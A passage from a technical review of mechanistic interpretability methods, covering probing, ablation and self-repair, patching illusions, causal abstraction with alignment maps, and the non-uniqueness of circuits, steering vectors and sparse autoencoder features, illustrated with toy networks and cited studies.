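Harding treats these three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A successful probe is enough to establish the information condition, but establishing the other two requires interventions.

To show that a model uses a property, an experimenter makes that property harder for every plausible probe to read, leaves the readings for other properties roughly unchanged, and checks that performance gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Erasing grammatical number should push both towards 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention would have changed the tense and left number intact.

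To show that a network misrepresents a property, the experimenter finds an input on which the network fails and changes the activations so that probes for the property give its true value. If the output then improves in the expected way, the original activations had misrepresented the property.

Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT's early activations at a noun represent whether the noun is singular or plural. Their probes could read number from these activations, so the information is there. Erasing it made BERT worse at choosing between "goes" and "go", which depends on number, and this is strong evidence that BERT uses the information. Erasing the directions that encode number in verbs did no harm at the noun, so the damage was fairly specific. The experiments don't completely rule out damage to other properties of the noun, since nobody can check them all.

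Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number but did not correct it, so their results don't establish whether BERT makes agreement errors because it misrepresents the noun's number. This could be tested by finding sentences where BERT prefers the wrong verb, such as "The boy that holds the keys go", and changing the activations at "boy" so that probes classify it as singular. If BERT then preferred "goes", its mistake would have come from misrepresenting the noun. If it still preferred "go", the mistake probably arose later, perhaps because "keys" had influenced the verb.

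Philosophers disagree about whether the misrepresentation condition is necessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops this one. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include misrepresentation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three conditions to a small network that judges whether pairs of things are the same. When the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong answer, the paper argues that it is natural to describe the network as having misrepresented them.

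The correcting network gives a practical reason to keep the condition. It uses h2 as a copy of x2, but h2 also matches x1 in 90% of training cases, and ablating h2 to zero reduces the output's accuracy from 100% to 50%. From these two results, an experimenter might conclude that h2 represents x1. On the input (0, 1), h2 is 1 and x1 is 0, so the experimenter would expect setting h2 to 0 to correct an error. Instead, it changes the output from 0, which is right, to 1, which is wrong. Erasing x1 from h2 necessarily erases x2, so Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged would also expose the mistake, but only if the experimenter thought to check x2.

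## Where interventions mislead

An intervention can leave the output unchanged even though the network depends on the signal that the experimenter removed. This happens in the earlier network with the extra neuron h4. Reduced to a single input x, which is 0 or 1, its output is the larger of two copies of x:

h1 = x and h4 = x

y = max(h1, h4)

When x is 1, setting either neuron alone to zero doesn't change the output, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. An experimenter who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that neither affects the output, even though the output depends only on these two neurons.

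Interventions can miss causes when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would not show that either was a cause.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component has a small but measurable effect. Researchers can still miss it because they often keep only components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. Mueller therefore recommends activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active. When x is 0, setting either h1 or h4 to 1 changes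 the output to 1, which reveals both neurons.

### Self-repair in language models

Language models have a related problem called self-repair. When someone removes one component, later components change in ways that partly make up for the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much it adds to the score of the model's most likely next word. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose something they may rely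 on.

When researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later attention layer often added more to the most likely word's score, and some late layers that normally lower that score lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute only about 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

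Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect in several families of models when they removed single attention heads, the units within an attention layer. It was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next. Possibly 30% of it came from simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which increases every other contribution. If S′ is the new value of S, then

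change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the old score is 10, the removed head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no later head or neuron has responded to the removal. If S/S′ were 1.06, the score would rise by 0.07, so a helpful head would look harmful.

The word "repair" suggests a mechanism that comes into action when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units then contributed to the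 verdict. They write the signal's strength as λ, which is 1 at its normal value and −1 at its value on the opposite statement. For 68 of the units, the contribution changed with λ in roughly a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ.

If b is 1 and γ is −3, for example, the unit contributes −2 on a normal run and +1 when λ is 0. The unit opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal removes the opposition. An experimenter who saw only these two results might think that the unit had switched on to replace the missing signal. Of the 68 units, 52 had a negative γ. The lines also predicted results at strengths that the researchers had not used to fit them. This is good evidence against a switch in these models, but it covers one task and one position in the text, so self-repair may have other causes elsewhere.

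Compensation for removed components, whatever its cause, makes backup components hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known case. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three of its attention heads help copy that name to the output. The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. When the researchers removed the backups too, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

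Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. Their method measures a head's ablation effect once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a backup head above a non-backup head in 94% of comparisons, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, researchers have to specify the main heads first. In the max example, single ablations would give them no reason to start with either neuron.

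### The patching illusion

Patching can also produce an effect through a signal that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole component.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 and a2. The first is +1 when some concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on every input, and the output equals it. The activations are therefore (1, 0) in a case with the concept and (−1, 0) in a case without it. An experimenter patches from the first case into the second.

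To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter reads both cases along v and adds the difference:

new activations = old activations + (reading of source − reading of target) × v.

The diagonal direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The readings are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so the intervention adds √2 × v = (1, 1). This changes the activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and the output from 0 to 1.

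| What the experimenter patches | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| a1 only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| a2 only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both activations in full | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal correlates with the concept because of a1 and affects the output because of a2. So it passes both a probing test and an intervention test, even though neither a1 nor a2 carries the concept to the output. Makelov and colleagues call a1 disconnected and a2 dormant.

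In another version they built, the network does use the concept. A third activation, a3, copies the input x, as a1 does, and the output is 2a2 + a3, which equals x because a2 is 0 for every input. Patching a3 from an input of 1 into an input of −1 changes the output to 1. Patching along the diagonal of a1 and a2 sets (a1, a2, a3) to (0, 1, −1), so the output is also 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher can't tell from the outputs alone which patch followed the network's normal route.

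Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model depends on a signal for whether the repeated name comes first or second. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They applied it to the residual stream after layer 8 and to the 3,072 neurons in that layer's MLP. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

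| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| A trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP's results resemble the two-activation example. Patching one direction has a substantial effect, while patching all of the MLP's activity doesn't shift the output the intended way. Many signals in the MLP could be disconnected, because its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect on the output. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the researchers remove the part that the name-copying heads can't read.

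### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They first object to the test that removes a direction's disconnected part. In the three-activation network, raising a3 by 2 and lowering a2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the a3 direction also counts as disconnected. Removing that part changes the a3 direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along the result moves the output only 20% of the way to its new value. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine therefore fails the test.

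That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and patching along the rescaled direction produces the full change in the output. But with rescaling, the diagonal of a1 and a2 also passes the test, because its remaining part points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. So neither version of the test can identify the genuine direction in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not quite for the reason they give.

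They also consider the GPT-2 result too weak to need explaining, since a direction that changes 4.2% of answers does not, in their view, capture any relevant structure. The 46.7% figure can mislead because it measures a change in relative preference. If a model gives the correct name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are right, and reporting only one of these numbers would be misleading.

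The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the undisturbed network. In the two-activation example, we could replace a1 and a2 with their sum and difference, s = a1 + a2 and d = a1 − a2. On normal runs both s and d track the concept, and the output is (s − d)/2 = 0. On this description the network has two active signals that cancel, and the diagonal patch changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that such descriptions are possible and that they have no independent way to tell which explanation is true. They find cancellation less likely in GPT-2, partly because they could still find a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is their best evidence, since a direction that exists with random weights is probably not something the MLP learned. Wu and colleagues would still call the direction a fact about the geometry of the activations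 that a good method should be able to find.

### Choosing a replacement value and a measure

Ablation is supposed to remove a signal, but it may reverse or strengthen the signal instead. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a replacement value v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where Δ is the neuron's value on the opposite statement minus its value on the current one, and m is the midpoint between them. At λ = 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false. The table applies the formula to three invented neurons.

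| Value on the true statement | Value on the false statement | λ after setting the neuron to zero on the true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 |
| 3.1 | 2.9 | −30 |

The first ablation removes the signal, but the second reverses it and makes it three times as strong. Setting the same neuron to zero on the false statement gives λ = +3, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was meant to remove. Replacing a neuron's value with its average over many statements usually works better because the average tends to be near the midpoint, but it can still be far from the midpoint of a particular pair. Rushing and Nanda also found that zero ablation of one head could increase the score of the correct word even when the head had been raising that score.

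The choice of output measure can also hide causes. In the correcting network, the output depends on h2 and h2 depends on x2, but changing x2 leaves the output the same because its effects through h2 and h3 cancel. In Mueller's everyday example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. An account that included only what survival depends on would leave out the boulder, which is why the hiker ducked.

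Something similar happened with a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which other researchers had found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit included a feature for the next number in a sequence but nothing that fed into that feature, because the researchers had measured effects only on the model's final answer. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found earlier features that detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. However, a search for all such local causes can return too many to understand.

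### States the network never enters on its own

The diagonal patch works by setting a2 to 1, a value it never has on a normal run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching often creates such states. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. This can happen with any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the axes.

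The researchers also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search and reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, produce unnatural activations in practice. Replacing activations with their average can do the same. In an example that Mueller repeats, two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, so averaging moves them to the centre, a point they never reach naturally.

Grant and colleagues call an unnatural state harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a previously inactive pathway. The same state can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another. In the two-activation example, the state (0, 1) correctly shows what the output would be if a2 were 1, but it is misleading about how the network handles the concept.

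Unnatural states shouldn't be banned altogether, because researchers must create them to separate signals that always occur together. If x1 and x2 always agreed in the toy network, h1 and h2 would always be equal on normal runs. Changing h2 alone would then create a new state, but it would correctly show that the output ignores h2. Rather than ban unnatural states, Grant and colleagues train the intervention to keep activations closer to natural ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that this reduces the overall divergence without targeting the pernicious part, and provides test cases where the misleading interventions are known in advance.

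### Steering towards refusal

Steering is especially easy to misread because its effects are often so visible. If researchers add a direction to a chatbot's activations and the chatbot then refuses harmless requests, they have shown that adding the direction can cause refusal, but not that the chatbot uses this direction when it refuses without steering.

Suppose a chatbot refuses if either of two neurons is on. One detects harmful requests, and the other is off on every normal input. Steering with the second neuron makes the chatbot refuse every time, which could wrongly suggest that this neuron contributes to normal refusals. Removing it on harmful requests would reveal the mistake, since the chatbot would still refuse. But if both neurons detected harmful requests, removing either one would also change nothing, even though both contributed to refusals.

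Fact editing can control a model's output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A method called ROME changes the weights of one MLP layer so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Other researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues found that in many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction that relies on a disconnected part. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it means that a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the original fact.

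To show that a network computes with a direction, researchers need evidence of what sets the direction and what responds to it. Makelov and colleagues have both kinds of evidence for their direction in the residual stream. The heads that stop the model from predicting the repeated name write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. For refusal, the equivalent would be to show that earlier components set the direction on harmful requests and that later components respond to it at the strength it has without intervention.

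### Careless use or a deeper weakness

Most of these mistakes come from concluding too much from a correct result. The diagonal patch does change the output, and removing h1 in the max example does leave it unchanged. Using correlations instead would not help, because recordings of h1, h4 and an unconnected copy of x would be identical. Researchers found the mistakes by intervening further. They removed backups along with the main heads, took out the disconnected part of a direction, or varied the strength of a signal. Mueller likewise concludes that counterfactual tests are adequate for neural networks if researchers interpret them correctly.

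Even researchers who interpret every result correctly are limited by how many combinations of components they can test. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly 4 trillion groups of eight. Nobody can remove every group, so when removing a head has no effect, there may always be an untested combination in which it matters. A positive result is less vulnerable, because it establishes that the component can affect the output under the tested conditions. It doesn't establish that the component does so on normal runs, and the untested combinations matter for that question too.

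## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why the match may not be unique

An intervention on one signal can show that the signal matters without showing what the network computes with it. To test a claim about the computation, researchers can write a simple algorithm, specify which parts of the network correspond to its variables, and make matching changes to the algorithm and the network. If the two always respond the same way, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

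*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory and uses it to describe ablation, activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders.

### Swapping a partial sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers without error, and someone proposes that it does so in two steps:

s = x + y

output = s + z

The test goes as follows:

1. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to play the role of s, such as one internal neuron.
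2. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The algorithm computes s = 3 and outputs 6.
3. Run both on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The algorithm computes s = 9 and outputs 15.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input again, but replace s with 9. It outputs 9 + 3 = 12.
5. Run the network on the base input again, but give the chosen neuron the activation it had on the source input. If the neuron plays the role of s, the network also outputs 12.

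This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a precise prediction. If the network still output 6, the neuron would have had no effect. If it output 15, the neuron would probably hold the whole total.

One pair of inputs is not enough to show which sum a neuron holds. Each source number here is 3 more than the base number, so a neuron that held y + z would also give 1 + 11 = 12. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with the base input (1, 3, 5) instead. With that input, a neuron that holds x + y gives 9 + 5 = 14, while one that holds y + z gives 1 + 11 = 12.

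Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested).

Even a useless match can score above zero. In the toy network, matching the variable v in the algorithm "v = x1, output = v" to h1 gives 100% accuracy. If v is matched to h2 instead, the swap never changes the output, which stays at the base input's x1. The base and source inputs have the same x1 in half of randomly chosen pairs, so the accuracy is still 50%.

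A variable may also correspond to several neurons together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network in which one neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and another computes ReLU(x2 − x1). Both activations are zero only when x1 = x2, so the pair can represent "the inputs are the same", though neither neuron can alone.

If parts of the algorithm can match groups of neurons, the number of possible matches is enormous. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests using probes to choose which matches to test.

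### Two adders

A variable may not correspond to any set of neurons at all. Here are two networks that add three numbers:

| Network | First neuron, h1 | Second neuron, h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step adder | x + y | z | h1 + h2 |
| One-step adder | x + y + z | x + y − z | h1 |

In the two-step adder, h1 passes the test for s. Neither neuron passes it in the one-step adder, where swapping h1 gives 15 and swapping h2 leaves the output at 6.

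But we can describe the one-step adder's activations with different numbers. Let s = (h1 + h2)/2, which equals x + y, and w = (h1 − h2)/2, which equals z. On the base input, s = 3 and w = 3, and on the source input, s = 9. If we replace s with 9, keep w at 3 and convert back to h1 and h2, we get h1 = 9 + 3 = 12 and h2 = 9 − 3 = 6. The network outputs 12, and the same procedure gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

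The conversion from (h1, h2) to (s, w) is an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates before the swap. This one turns the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2, trains an alignment map.

The one-step adder matches "add x and y, then add z" exactly, although none of its neurons holds x + y and its output depends only on the total. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that an exact match still holds after an invertible change of coordinates, but that the match doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

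### Why unrestricted maps can match anything

The alignment map for the one-step adder was simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, however complicated, then under five assumptions any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How realistic it is |
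|---|---|---|
| Someone could list all the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | It leaves plenty of activations that no input produces | True of text and digital images |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | Each layer keeps everything the algorithm might need | Almost certain for transformers, the usual design for language models, at the start of training; other networks can break it |
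| From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | The map can then obtain whatever output the algorithm requires | Language models may break it in theory, but it seems close to true in practice |
| The network has enough neurons, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer | Each variable needs a place | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
| The network performs the task correctly | The outputs must also match when nobody intervenes | Researchers seldom test algorithms on networks that fail |

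The proof turns the map into something like a lookup table. Suppose the map converts the activations for (1, 2, 3) into the codes (17.1, 17.2), and those for (4, 5, 6) into (42.1, 42.2). Each code alone identifies the input, so anyone with the table can work out from 42.1 that s = 9.

Swapping the first code gives (42.1, 17.2), a combination that no input produces, so the map can convert it back into any activations not already in use. It uses activations that make the network output 12, and it treats every other mixed combination in the same way. The map never runs out of unused activations, because uncountably many lead to each output and there are only countably many combinations. The test succeeds, but building the table already required working out that 9 + 3 = 12, so the network never had to add those numbers.

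The one-step adder shows why the second assumption matters. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h1 = 6 and h2 = 0, but y + z is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover y + z from those activations, so this layer cannot match the algorithm that adds y and z first. A network that discards information may therefore fail to match some algorithms, even if the maps are unrestricted.

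### Experiments on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training might never find one. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using invertible neural networks as the maps.

Their first task used four short lists of numbers. The network had to decide whether the answer to "are the first two lists the same?" agreed with the answer to "are the last two the same?". The obvious algorithm makes the two comparisons separately. Linear maps matched the network to this algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest that the network no longer kept the comparisons separate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

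The second task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. If the order is "Mary, John, John", the answer is the first name, and if it is "Mary, John, Mary", the answer is the second. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only those with at least 160 million had learned the task. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was almost perfect at every step, including before training.

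The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't perform the task, so here the experiments go further than the proof. But some of the other results fall short of it. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four lists, accuracy stayed at about 50%, probably because the map was too small. The map for the names task no longer worked well when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

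The maps failed on new names, as one would expect of lookup tables. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this failure, because the maps worked on new sentences that used familiar names. Researchers who want to know whether a map reflects the network therefore need to test it on inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit it. They can also fit the same kind of map to randomised copies of the network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for probes.

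### What linear maps take for granted

Most researchers avoid lookup tables by allowing only linear maps, which read fixed directions in the activations. They therefore assume that the network encodes variables along directions, since swapping directions can't reveal a variable encoded any other way. Researchers who swap single neurons face a similar limit, because they can find a variable only if particular neurons hold it.

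Suppose a network encodes a variable v as distance from the origin of a plane, with v = 0 on a circle of radius 1 and v = 1 on a circle of radius 2. The base activations are (1, 0) and the source activations are (0, 2). Replacing the first base coordinate with the source's gives (0, 0), and replacing the second gives (1, 2), which is √5, or about 2.24, from the origin. Neither point lies on either circle. If a map first converts each point into a distance and an angle, replacing the base distance with the source distance gives (2, 0), which lies on the larger circle.

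When a linear map fails, the network may not use the variable, or it may encode the variable nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such encodings, arranging the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma, because linear maps can miss real variables, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network doesn't use. Researchers had much the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did.

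Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago. On an early view, a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping from its states to the algorithm's states preserves the steps between them. Critics replied with "triviality arguments", which hold that far too many systems would qualify if the mapping had enough freedom. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* treats the choice of alignment maps as a new version of this dispute and recommends approaching it through generalisation and prediction. The experiment with new names supports that advice because it distinguished between maps that looked equally good on familiar inputs.

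### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) makes it harder to rely on linear maps. It describes a hypothetical neuron added to a language model that already makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female, and nothing later in the model uses it. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping in the value along the diagonal between them from a source sentence about a woman then turns "The man next to the counter is" into "The man next to the counter are", so the model seems to choose its verbs by gender.

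The geometry is the same as in the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described. But here the model normally uses the direction that changes the output, and that direction belongs to a different concept from the one the swap appears to reveal.

A simple check would expose this parasite. The proposed algorithm gives "are" for a sentence about one woman, but the model still gives its normal "is" after a swap between two sentences about women. Parasites are harder to detect when the proposed algorithm gives the same outputs as the network on ordinary runs, as it does for the one-step adder.

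The paper reports that distributed alignment search, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, finds parasite features in pretrained language models on agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. So although linear maps rule out lookup tables, high accuracy with a linear map still needs supporting evidence about what the network does on runs without intervention.

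### Identifiability

These results all concern identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative, except those that differ only in ways the researchers have decided don't matter. For example, outputs alone can't identify which of the two adders a network is, because both output the correct sum. Swapping h2 distinguishes them, because it changes the two-step adder's output but not the one-step adder's. But if the researchers decide that the choice of coordinates doesn't matter, the two adders count as the same network.

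Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit a single network. They trained networks on simple logical tasks and kept them small enough to check every candidate. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two ways:

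- Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that reproduced its behaviour and then for ways to read each circuit as a combination of logical operations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each, which makes about 45,500 explanations.
- Starting from candidate algorithms, they looked for places in the network where each algorithm might be implemented. They found 159 mappings that passed.

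Several circuits can fit the same network. In the earlier network, where y = max(h1, h4) and both neurons copy x, a circuit with only h1 reproduces every output, as do a circuit with only h4 and a circuit with both.

A single circuit can have several readings because its neurons hold numbers, and we choose which numbers count as true. Suppose a circuit computes XOR as g1 − 2g2, where g1 = x1 + x2 and g2 is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. We can read g1 as "at least one input is on" if we treat 1 and 2 as true, or equally correctly as "neither input is on" if we treat 0 as true.

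The total of 45,500 may exaggerate the disagreement, because some of the explanations could be the same one under different names. The 85 circuits are more troubling, since they contain different parts of the network and so imply different answers about which parts matter. The networks were also tiny. A large language model has far more possible circuits, though nobody can count how many of them fit.

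The same problem affects comparisons between networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study when two models share an interpretation. They point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and that even a fixed network and a fixed algorithm can be aligned in more than one way.

### Autoencoders that learn different features

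Sparse autoencoders offer another way to test for uniqueness, because researchers can train one twice and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the overall similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both its input weights and its output direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

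| Network | Features in each autoencoder | Features shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | About 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.10.

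A defender of autoencoders could argue that each run finds a different selection of features because a network has more real features than one autoencoder can hold. This argument fails if every feature is equally likely to be found. If each run had a 42% chance of finding any given feature, two runs would share 42% of their features, as the Pythia runs did. But a feature from one run would be missing from eight others with probability 0.58^8, or about 1%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. The argument might still work if some features are much harder to find than others.

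The amount of disagreement also depends on how the autoencoders are designed and trained. Those in the table used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input. Autoencoders that use ReLU and a penalty on the total strength of their features agreed more. Earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. Longer training increased agreement, and adding features reduced it.

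Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses, and their evidence supports this. Perfect agreement between autoencoders would not have shown that they do list the network's features, because two autoencoders with the same objective could both learn a feature that the network never uses, such as the diagonal "both inputs are on" in the toy network.

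### The remixing argument

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a good fit reveals the right features. Call an autoencoder's step from activations a to features the encoder, r, and its step back the decoder, q. Now take any invertible function m, such as a rotation. Replace the encoder with one that applies r and then undoes m, and replace the decoder with one that applies m and then q. The new reconstruction is

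q(m(m⁻¹(r(a)))) = q(r(a)),

exactly the same as before. The reconstruction error therefore can't favour one set of features over the other. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one solution might have separate features for speech and music, while another that fits equally well blends the two in every feature.

The sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders weakens this argument, because it is not the same for all remixes. If one feature has strength 3 and another has strength 0, the total is 3. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two features of strength 2.12 each, for a total of 4.24, so the original pair has the lower penalty. However, the sparsest features need not be the ones the network uses. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the objective's many local optima, since training can settle on different ones.

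A network's architecture can also favor one match over another. In the adders, we could remix the neurons freely because each layer only multiplied and added. If a neuron applies ReLU, rotating its layer's inputs to the ReLU generally changes the result, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons as special. The residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own, so the remixing argument applies to it more strongly.

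Steering directions may not be unique either. In the toy network, adding (1, 0) to the activations has the same effect as adding (1, 5), because h2 doesn't affect the output. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many directions can steer a model indistinguishably under realistic conditions. In its experiments, adding components perpendicular to a steering direction made almost no difference to how well the steering worked. The paper also shows that further assumptions, such as sparsity, or tests in several settings can make the direction identifiable.

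### When several descriptions are true

Some people think an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic position on which an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. On this view, several explanations can be true together if they predict the same results for the same interventions, just as a temperature can be both 20 °C and 68 °F.

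Both descriptions of the one-step adder meet this condition. In the table, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the swapped values come from (4, 5, 6).

| Swap | Prediction from h1 and h2 | Prediction from s and w |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | h1 = 15, so the output is 15 | s = 7.5 and w = 7.5, so the output is 15 |
| h2 | h1 = 6, so the output is 6 | s = 4.5 and w = 1.5, so the output is 6 |
| s | h1 = 12, so the output is 12 | s = 9 and w = 3, so the output is 12 |

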